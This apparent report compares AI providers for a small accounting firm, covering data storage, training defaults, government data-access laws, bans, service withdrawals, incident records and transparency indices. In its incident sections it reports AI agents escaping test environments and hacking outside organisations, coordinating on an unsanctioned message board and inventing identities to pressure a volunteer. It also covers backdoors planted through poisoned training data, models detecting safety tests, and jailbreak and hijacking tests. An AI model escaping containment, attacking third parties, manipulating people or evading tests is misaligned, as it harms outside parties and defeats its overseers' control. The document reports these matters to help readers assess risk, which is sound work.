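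The lack of a known backdoor is only weak reassurance, since a good one would be hard to detect. But avoiding Chinese developers wouldn't remove the risk, because developers everywhere collect training text from the internet, where anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of several sizes. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so one that makes a model write subtly flawed code may be harder to plant.

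The accountants can limit the damage by having someone review the code and scan it for known flaws before they use it. They should do this whichever model wrote it. Code can be checked before it does any harm, unlike client files that have already been sent outside the firm.

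## Data handling and the powers of home governments

Once a client's file leaves the accountants' office, what happens to it depends on three things that can change even when the model stays the same: which company runs the model, what that company's terms allow, and which governments can give that company orders.

### One message, three routes

Suppose an accountant pastes a client's bank statement into a chat and asks for a summary. Encryption protects the text on its way to the server, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. Whoever runs the server can therefore read the statement, store it or show it to a reviewer. The table compares three ways of using a DeepSeek model.

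| | DeepSeek's own app | A European host that downloaded the model | A copy on the firm's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the statement | DeepSeek, companies in its group and its contractors | The host and its contractors | The firm and whoever maintains its server |
| Storage time | As long as the account exists, unless the user deletes the chat | As long as the contract allows | As long as the firm chooses |
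| Use in training | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the contract allows it | Only if the firm does it |
| State best placed to demand it | China | The host's country, and its parent company's if that is different | The firm's own country |

The first column is based on DeepSeek's privacy policy (DeepSeek, 2026), updated in February, and its terms of use (DeepSeek, 2026), updated in March. DeepSeek stores users' data in China. It asks users not to submit sensitive personal data, such as information about health or religion, but a bank statement can reveal both through payments to a clinic or a church.

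Under the terms, the accountants would also confirm that they had all the permissions needed to submit the client's data. If DeepSeek then mishandled the data, it would owe them at most $100 or what they had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater, as far as the law allows such a limit. This leaves DeepSeek with little to lose, but OpenAI has used the same limit in its consumer terms, so it isn't peculiar to Chinese providers. A foreign customer may find it harder to sue DeepSeek, though, because Chinese law governed its terms in early 2025, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Ropes & Gray.

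The second column applies only if the host runs the model itself. If a European company instead builds an app that forwards every message to DeepSeek's own service, the bank statement goes to China. The two products may look identical to a customer, so the accountants would have to ask where the model runs. DeepSeek's privacy policy doesn't cover people who use other companies' apps, and it leaves those companies to explain what happens to the data.

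A local copy gives the firm the most control. Tran and colleagues cite organisations in medicine and journalism that adopted open models to avoid risking client or patient data. But a large model needs expensive hardware, and a firm of twelve people may protect its server less well than a professional host would.

Western companies can run most of the Chinese models they use on their own hardware because the weights are open, but they cannot do this with Claude or the main GPT models. For a buyer who cares most about keeping text in-house, whether the weights are open may matter more than the developer's nationality.

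### What the providers' terms allow

A provider's country is a poor guide to whether it trains on users' chats, because most providers do. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention the subject, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot.

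The table combines their findings for four of these companies with newer policies from OpenAI and DeepSeek. The rows for Anthropic, Google and Meta reflect their 2025 policies.

| Provider | Trains on consumers' chats by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 30 days for users who opt out of training, otherwise five years |
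| Google | Yes | Unclear | 18 months by default, but three years if a person has reviewed them |
| Meta | Yes | No clear way | As long as Meta needs them for its products, legal duties or interests |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | As long as the account exists |

It is unclear whether Google offers an opt-out, because King and colleagues write in their summary that it does but elsewhere that it doesn't give users a clear way to opt out. xAI and the French company Mistral also trained on consumers' chats by default in 2025 and let users opt out. American, Chinese and European providers were much alike in this respect.

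The providers differ more in where they store data. DeepSeek stores it in China. According to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI processes Europeans' data on servers in the United States and in other countries where it, its partners or its suppliers operate. Mistral stored data in the EU by default in 2025.

Even if a user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in it, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI can keep a deleted chat for more than 30 days for legal or security reasons, and the 30-day limit doesn't apply to text that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. Deleting a chat also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

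A provider's terms can also change while the company and its home country stay the same. Under an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company trained on a user's chats only if the user agreed or reported them, or if its safety systems had flagged them. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on chats unless the user opted out. Someone who had chosen Anthropic for its earlier policy would have had to notice the change and opt out.

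The American developers in King and colleagues' study differed a good deal in how they handled users' data. Microsoft said it removed names, addresses and other identifying details before training, while Amazon, Google and Meta made no such commitment. Google and OpenAI disclosed that people might read chats to improve their models, and Google warned users not to enter anything confidential. Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, Microsoft accepted them but didn't train on their chats, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they agreed.

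For the accountants, the type of plan probably matters more than any of this. King and colleagues found that developers typically excluded business customers' data from training, and OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says that, by default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business plans or its API (the connection through which other software uses a model). An employee who pastes the bank statement into a free personal account loses that protection, even if the firm pays for a business plan with the same provider.

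All of this describes what companies promise, which is easier to compare than what they do. Even the promises can be hard to find. King and colleagues needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on disclosure, gave DeepSeek zero for its disclosure of the usage data in its training.

### What the law lets governments demand

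A provider can hand over a user's chats without breaking its privacy policy, because these policies make exceptions for legal demands. DeepSeek and OpenAI both reserve the right to share data with public authorities if they believe in good faith that they have to. They differ in which authorities can make such demands, and how.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, they must also cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must follow a strict approval procedure, but the law doesn't require approval from an independent court. Moonshot's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026) assures users that the company strictly complies with the Data Security Law, which protects data in some ways but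 also contains this duty to cooperate.

China's foreign ministry said in February 2025 that the government had never asked companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. This offers foreign customers little reassurance, because a demand under these laws would be legal.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 also requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if the data are stored in another country. American courts can therefore order an American company to hand over customers' files from a data centre it runs in Frankfurt. To get the content of a chat in a criminal case, investigators generally need a warrant, which a judge can issue only after finding probable cause.

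Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives foreigners less protection than Americans. Congress created it in 2008 and has renewed it several times. The two-year renewal passed in April 2024 let US agencies target foreigners outside the country and require communications companies to help. A special court approved the general rules each year but did not approve individual targets. The 2024 version also covered most companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, so it probably applied to AI hosts as well as developers.

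In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. A foreign court's order does not by itself justify a transfer, which must be supported by an international agreement or another of the regulation's grounds. US law can therefore require an American provider with European customers to hand over data that EU law bars it from transferring.

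The EU treats the United States and China differently on data protection. Since 2023 it has accepted that American companies in a certification scheme protect personal data adequately, and it has made no such decision about China. But its highest court struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

European governments can demand data too. A 2023 EU regulation, due to apply from August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce evidence, normally within ten days. The GDPR doesn't govern what member states' intelligence agencies do for national security. Using a European host therefore replaces access by the Chinese state with access by European states, which a European firm is already subject to.

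All of these governments can compel companies to hand over data. They differ mainly in how far a company can resist. American and European providers can challenge demands in independent courts and sometimes win, while there is no known case of a Chinese AI company publicly fighting a demand from state security. American citizens are also better protected from American surveillance than foreigners are, so the same provider can carry different risks for different customers.

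### What governments are known to have done

Public evidence of government access is much better for the United States than for China. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency used Section 702 to collect data from companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. US intelligence agencies reported about 269,000 Section 702 targets for 2023, but that figure doesn't show whether any of the data came from chatbots. Criminal investigators have used chatbot data. A warrant that became public in October 2025 ordered OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user in a child abuse case.

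A private lawsuit affected far more people. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. The order ended in September. According to OpenAI, only a small legal and security team could open the preserved data, and only to meet legal obligations. In January 2026, a judge upheld another order in the dispute, requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats without identifying details. Users who had relied on OpenAI's 30-day deletion period couldn't have predicted these orders from the company's home country or safety record.

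Nobody appears to have published a documented case of the Chinese government obtaining a foreign user's chats from DeepSeek. In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance system, but gave no evidence that outsiders could check. The US government has an interest in making such a claim, but it may also have intelligence it can't publish.

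The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Chinese law punishes people who reveal secrets about intelligence work, so a company that received a demand would have strong reason to keep quiet. The same caution applies to Section 702, because companies generally can't disclose individual orders under it. We know more about American surveillance partly because of leaks, courts and official statistics, so counting known cases would make the more open country look worse.

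US law can require American companies to hand over data they store in Europe. In June 2025, a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened.

How much this matters to the accountants depends on their clients. Intelligence services have little interest in a bakery's tax return, but more in the records of a company that makes parts for fighter jets or one that a Chinese state company wants to buy. The graduate student in Shanghai who took her complaints about her university to ChatGPT reasoned the same way.

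### What regulators have found

Regulators have found specific faults in how DeepSeek handled data. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. The Garante found this answer wholly insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

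DeepSeek has since changed its stated position. Its 2026 privacy policy includes a supplement for Europe that gives a legal basis for each use of personal data and names a representative for users in the EU and Britain. However, the company still sends these users' data to China. Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful in June 2025, citing these transfers.

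South Korea's privacy regulator gathered more detailed evidence about DeepSeek. Downloads of the app stopped in February 2025 while the regulator investigated. In April it reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. One recipient, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance, had also received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it had used the company's services to improve security and the user experience, and that it had stopped sending the prompts. The app returned to South Korean stores later that month.

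These findings concern data transferred to companies. They don't show that the Chinese government received any of it, and they did not involve copies of the model on other companies' servers.

European and Korean regulators have acted against American providers too. The Garante blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, almost two years before its order against DeepSeek. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, finding among other things that the company had trained on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. South Korea's regulator gave OpenAI a small fine in 2023 over a leak of users' details.

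The closest comparison between the United States and China comes from social media. In May 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European Facebook users' data to the United States without enough protection from surveillance there. Two years later it fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for failing to show that European data accessible to staff in China was protected as well as it would be in the EU. Fines depend partly on a company's size, so Meta's larger fine doesn't mean that the transfers to the United States were more dangerous.

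### Government bans

Most government bans on DeepSeek have covered only official devices or systems. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) lists Australia, which banned DeepSeek from all government devices in February 2025, and the Czech Republic, which barred its public administration from using the company's services that July. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries also blocked DeepSeek on their computers.

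Several American states acted in the same weeks. The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 46* (2025) banned DeepSeek's applications from the state's devices and wireless networks. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the governor's reasons included possible access by the Chinese government, unencrypted data transmission and weak resistance to jailbreaks. The first risk comes from China's laws, the second from careless engineering in the app, and the third from the model's training. Banning the app deals with the first two, but the third remains if a state agency uses the same model through another host.

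Other states considered bans based on the developer's nationality. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes bills in Georgia and Kansas that would have banned DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models from state devices. Such a ban would apply to a Chinese developer even if nobody had examined its app.

In October 2026 the US government published a much broader order, in which the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology, but it doesn't apply to private businesses or individuals. It dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek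 from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

The American order is almost the opposite of the approach taken by the Czech cyber security agency, which focuses on where the data go and exempts DeepSeek models that run locally. The order would also make sense if the government worried about trained behaviour or hidden backdoors, which remain in any copy. It could equally be meant to keep public money away from a Chinese company and anyone who builds on its work.

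The broader rule is harder to enforce. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge. Vendors may not disclose which models their products use, as when Cursor used a Chinese model in Composer 2 without disclosing it.

China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, according to the Chinese state newspaper article *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026). The US government has also restricted an American provider, which gives some support to the view that these decisions also serve political ends. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic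 surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to be given that label, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

A government ban is an uncertain sign of how safe a provider is. The bans on DeepSeek rest partly on real findings about its app, while the dispute with Anthropic was about how the government could use its models. A customer who knew only that an agency had called each company a risk couldn't tell these cases apart.

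Restrictions can also apply to a whole company rather than its AI. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) directs military buyers to treat Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, as a Chinese military company for most purposes while a lawsuit is pending. That designation matters to defence suppliers, but it isn't evidence about how Qwen handles personal data such as bank statements.

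### Cutting off service

A home government can also stop a provider from serving its customers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, as described in a Harvard Law Review essay on the order. Commerce acted under export rules that let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. According to the essay, it is legally unsettled whether a model's reply to someone abroad is an export.

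The government was reacting to a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the risks were no different from those of other models on the market. According to CEPA, a foreign policy institute in Washington, the White House called the order a last resort, while Anthropic says it got a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

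The government later loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5, then on Fable 5, and by 1 July both models were available again. Customers had been without them for up to 19 days. If the accountants had built their work around Fable 5, they would have had to switch to another model in the meantime, whether or not they were American.

Test results would not have helped them predict this, because Fable 5 was among the hardest models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported in June that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation about a link to the Pentagon dispute.

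Other American providers may face the same risk. OpenAI limited the release of its most advanced model after the White House raised similar concerns, according to CEPA. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's voluntary testing framework has become a licensing system in practice. A delayed release disrupts customers much less than a withdrawal, though, because nobody depends on the model yet.

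The episode gave foreign buyers a reason unrelated to privacy to be wary of American AI. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to them as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said the government's willingness to remove the best models from foreign use undermined its own programme to export American AI.

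China could presumably make DeepSeek or Moonshot stop serving foreigners too. DeepSeek's terms of use don't guarantee that its service will remain available in any particular country. But neither government can switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. If Beijing closed DeepSeek's website tomorrow, the European host and the server in the accountants' office would keep working, but they would stop receiving new versions and fixes from the developer, which would matter more as the model aged.

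The protection comes from the open weights, not from the developer being Chinese, so OpenAI's gpt-oss offers it too. If China told its developers to stop releasing weights, which it could, buyers of future Chinese models would be as exposed as Anthropic's customers were in June.

### What depends on the developer's country and what on the host

Which governments can get the data depends mainly on who hosts the model. If a European company runs a downloaded copy, the Chinese government can't get the accountants' files through DeepSeek. The American government can get them if the host is an American cloud company, even if the model is Chinese and the server is in Germany. The accountants should therefore check who owns the host as well as where its servers are.

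How a provider stores user data and whether it trains on that data depend on the contract. Consumer plans from the United States and China have similar defaults, and a business plan can protect data far better than a consumer plan from the same company. Knowing the developer's country adds almost nothing to what a buyer can learn about storage and training by reading the terms for a few minutes.

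If a model's weights are closed, the risk of losing service depends on the developer's country, because the government there can stop the only company able to supply the model. With open weights, the accountants can change hosts or run their own copy.

A ban on buying a developer's products can apply wherever its models run. If the accountants ran a DeepSeek model in their own office, no client files would go to China, but they might still be unable to sell a US federal agency a service built on that model. The model would also keep its trained behaviour on any host.

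## Incident records and what providers disclose

A provider's history of incidents seems to be more direct evidence of its safety than the country it comes from. If a company has left customers' chats open to strangers, the accountants would want to know, wherever it is based. But an incident enters the record only if somebody notices it and makes it public, and providers differ a great deal in how hard they look for incidents and how much they publish about them.

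### A short record

These are seven of the better-known incidents at five providers.

| Provider | Date | What happened | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | An open database exposed users' chats | Security researchers |
| xAI | Around January 2026 | Users had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including minors | People who saw the images |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | An agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | Apparently OpenAI, in September |
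| OpenAI | July 2026 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI, within weeks |
| Anthropic | Disclosed July 2026 | Claude got out of test environments and breached three companies | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | August 2026 | Kimi K3 reportedly got out of a test environment | Security researchers |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | Outsiders got into its business systems | The outsiders, a security start-up |

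The DeepSeek incident is closest to what the accountants fear. Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including the text of chats. DeepSeek closed it within about an hour of hearing from Wiz, but it was so easy to find that others may have found it too. The fault was in DeepSeek's own service, so it didn't affect anyone who ran a DeepSeek model elsewhere.

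The intrusion at Anthropic exposed less. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the start-up Cathedral got in within 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

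In three of the other cases, a provider's agents harmed organisations that weren't its customers. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a message board OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

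The evidence on Kimi K3 is thinner. One American company, Frontier Security, told Bloomberg that the model had escaped a test environment from the UK's AISI. Kimi K3 didn't try to attack other companies. Neither Moonshot nor AISI had commented when The Straits Times published the story as *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

### Why counts mislead

American providers have more recorded incidents than Chinese ones, five to two, but American models did better in most of the comparisons in hijacking and cheating tests. There are several reasons to distrust the incident count.

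Incident counts are hard to compare partly because providers differ in size. A provider with more customers and more agents running has more chances for something to go wrong. A fair comparison would divide incidents by use, but nobody publishes the figures needed to do this. Much of the traffic to Chinese models also runs on other companies' servers. If Kimi K3 deleted the accountants' files on a server in their office, Moonshot would never know unless the accountants complained.

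Another reason is capability. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. It had been testing agents on a hacking task, and in ten of 122 runs they took a total of 19 actions outside the task against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one run, Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code. A weaker model with the same tendencies might have failed at the first step, leaving no incident to report.

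Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and that it had misconfigured some of the prompts. The article quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who puts more weight on the people who gave the agents such tools and access. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, notes that several developers' models behave like this, so the behavior may not come from a quirk in one company's training. If he is right, such incidents are evidence about capable agents in general and give little reason to prefer one developer over another.

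The largest distortion in incident records probably comes from differences in detection and disclosure, because a company that never looked for incidents would have none to publish. We know about those 19 actions because AISI monitored its network, investigated and published a report within eight days. According to Fortune, OpenAI had itself published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October.

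### Two providers with the same true rate

Suppose that providers A and B each have 50 incidents a year. An incident can become public because the provider detects and publishes it, or because outsiders find it. If these happen independently:

share made public = 1 − (1 − share detected × share published) × (1 − share found by outsiders)

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 50 | 50 |
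| Share the provider detects | 75% | 50% |
| Share of those it publishes | 80% | 0% |
| Share outsiders find | 10% | 10% |
| Incidents made public | 32 | 5 |

The share of incidents made public is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 64% for A and 10% for B. A looks more than six times as dangerous as B, although they are equally safe. If A halved its true incidents to 25, 16 would still be public, more than three times as many as for B. If A still had 50 incidents but improved its monitoring enough to detect them all, its public record would grow from 32 to 41, and a buyer who counts incidents would think it had become less safe.

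One partial remedy is to count only the incidents that outsiders found, which gives five for each provider. In the list of seven, outsiders exposed four incidents, two at American providers and two at Chinese ones. The American providers' higher total came entirely from incidents the companies apparently reported themselves.

This remedy works only if outsiders examine all providers equally closely, which they don't do. Most safety testing was designed around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which leaves Chinese models less examined, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Outsiders can also examine open weights much more thoroughly than a company's internal systems.

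Small incident counts are also hard to compare. If two providers each average two public incidents a year, their counts in any given year will differ by at least two about 44% of the time by chance alone. A gap of that size shouldn't lead the accountants to switch providers.

How a provider responds to incidents may be more informative than how many it has, but responses also vary within a company. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within weeks, but Australia waited months to hear about the Medicare incident. Records would be easier to compare if all providers had the same duty to report. In October 2026, the US government's AI task force ordered work on incident reporting mechanisms, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

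### Two indices

Since an incident record depends so much on disclosure, it helps to know how much each provider discloses. Two indices try to measure this.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on what they disclose, using 100 indicators. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses the information, whether or not what it discloses is good. Of the indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its risks, and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 89% of the scores. They then discussed the rest, and companies could respond before the scores became final.

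The second is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It relies more on judgement. Seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

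| Company | Country | Transparency Index | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | 95 | – |
| Writer | United States | 72 | – |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 66 | – |
| Anthropic | United States | 46 | 2.66 |
| Google | United States | 41 | 2.01 |
| Amazon | United States | 39 | – |
| OpenAI | United States | 35 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | 0.47 |
| Meta | United States | 31 | 1.32 |
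| Alibaba | China | 26 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | France | 18 | 0.33 |
| xAI | United States | 14 | 0.65 |
| Midjourney | United States | 14 | – |
| Z.ai | China | – | 0.88 |

A provider's country is a poor guide to its transparency score. Among the eleven American and Chinese companies, country explains about 6% of the variance in scores, less than the 10% that a meaningless label would explain on average. American companies have both the highest score and the two lowest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency.

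Country matters more in the Safety Index, where it explains 43% of the variance in scores among the eight American and Chinese companies, compared with 14% for a meaningless label. The American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 American-Chinese pairs. The gap is widest in safety frameworks, where experts grade companies' published plans for managing risk and the American company scores higher in all 15 pairs. It is narrower in current harms, which includes benchmark results and the record of incidents. There the American company scores higher in nine pairs, lower in five and the same in one.

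### Safety tests that nobody can read

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 to see whether the developers publish safety tests. It found published safety results for 31 of those specific models, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had results by launch day. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

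The 3.6% figure probably makes the situation look worse than it is for a typical buyer. It counts a minor variant of a model as much as a flagship, and it includes years when few developers anywhere published such tests. The companies may also have tested privately. Without an American figure calculated the same way, the 3.6% can't show how far behind Chinese developers are. Wan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison for flagship models. Four of the 13 companies they studied tested for risks before release and published the results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Neither Chinese company did both, but neither did Google, Meta, Amazon or xAI.

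Some Chinese developers have recently begun to disclose more. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) describes a test result that MiniMax published about its new model, M4. The model could combine software flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax then strengthened those systems and kept some of M4's abilities out of the public version.

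### Objections to the indices

Critics can fairly object that the Safety Index's criteria are Western. Five of the ten indicators in its information-sharing domain concern voluntary acts. These include reporting to the G7, which China doesn't belong to, signing an EU code of practice, and answering a survey from the Future of Life Institute, which produces the index. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. The institute acknowledges the difficulty. American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies tend to follow government standards, including draft rules, and it isn't obvious which predicts behaviour better. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules, and one of the seven reviewers works in Beijing. Mistral came last and xAI came behind Z.ai and Alibaba, even though both are Western.

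Chinese rules can require developers to complete a security assessment and file with regulators before a public launch. Outsiders generally can't read the assessments, so an index based on public documents gives companies little credit for them. That is unfair to the developers, but the documents might not help the accountants much even if they were public. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the risks of the most advanced models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese regulators still focus on information security and content, and that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. A filing may therefore show that a model avoids banned topics without showing whether it resists planted instructions.

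Chinese bodies could close some of this gap by publishing test results. CAICT, the Chinese institute that runs safety benchmarks, invited companies to register for assessments in 2026 and planned to publicise the results, according to the newsletter ChinAI. But if registration is voluntary, companies that expect to do badly may not register.

Both indices can also give companies credit for what they write rather than what they do. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume that it is true. Its own reviewers were sceptical, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. DeepSeek had no safety framework when the institute collected its evidence, but Ma reports that it has since published a risk management policy. The policy could raise DeepSeek's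 grade in the next edition without making its existing models any safer.

Effort also affects the scores. The seven companies that prepared their own reports for the Transparency Index average 54 points, while the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, left this to the researchers and average 25. The companies that took part may be more open in general, but they also had staff to find and submit the right documents.

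### Do high-ranking companies make safer models?

Despite these weaknesses, companies' Safety Index ranks match their results in PromptArmor's hijacking test quite well. The comparison below uses the average success rate of attacks on each developer's models.

| Company | Rank on the Safety Index | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 10.0% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 20.5% |
| Google | 3 | 9.7% |
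| Meta | 4 | 26.9% |
| Z.ai | 5 | 38.1% |
| Alibaba | 6 | 33.4% |
| xAI | 7 | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 50.5% |

In 24 of the 28 pairs of companies, the one with the better rank also has the lower attack success rate. The rank correlation is 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the two orders are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. With eight companies, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation this strong in either direction about 1% of the time or less.

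The index also does slightly better than the country label. In the 15 pairs of an American and a Chinese company, a buyer who followed the index would choose the more robust company 14 times, compared with 12 for a buyer who always chose the American one. The whole difference comes from xAI, which ranks below two of the three Chinese companies. Unlike the country label, the index can also help a buyer choose between two companies from the same country, and it is right in 10 of those 13 pairs.

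The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before many of the models PromptArmor tested were released, so the reviewers couldn't have just copied the results. But they had seen how earlier models did on other safety benchmarks. Companies with large safety teams probably publish more documents and also do more to prevent hijacking, which would explain the link between the two. Publishing documents is unlikely to make a model harder to hijack. If so, the link could weaken once companies learn that good documentation improves their rank.

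The Transparency Index shows a similar pattern. For the seven companies that are also in PromptArmor's table, the rank correlation is 0.86. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three most transparent companies, aren't in the table, so there is no evidence here that the highest scorers make the most robust agents.

Other tests fit the rankings less well. Google ranks third on the Safety Index, yet FAR.AI could break its model's safeguards for less than $300. Z.ai published nothing about hijacking, but its GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack that CAISI tried. According to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*, the testing company Holistic AI found in November 2025 that MiniMax M2 and Claude resisted every jailbreak it tried, while Kimi K2 resisted only 42%. MiniMax M2 and Kimi K2 both come from Chinese developers on SemiAnalysis's list, so a buyer could not have told them apart by country or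 by the low overall rate of disclosure.

### Open weights and open conduct

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives only weak evidence that developers of open-weight models are open in general. The five developers of open-weight models average 50 points and the eight others 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more widely used, average only 30. The paper concludes that openness correlates with transparency but doesn't guarantee it.

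The kind of information these companies disclose differs too. The table shows the share of indicators that five companies satisfied on three subjects.

| Subject | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the model is built | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Its risks and how the company tested them | 20% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
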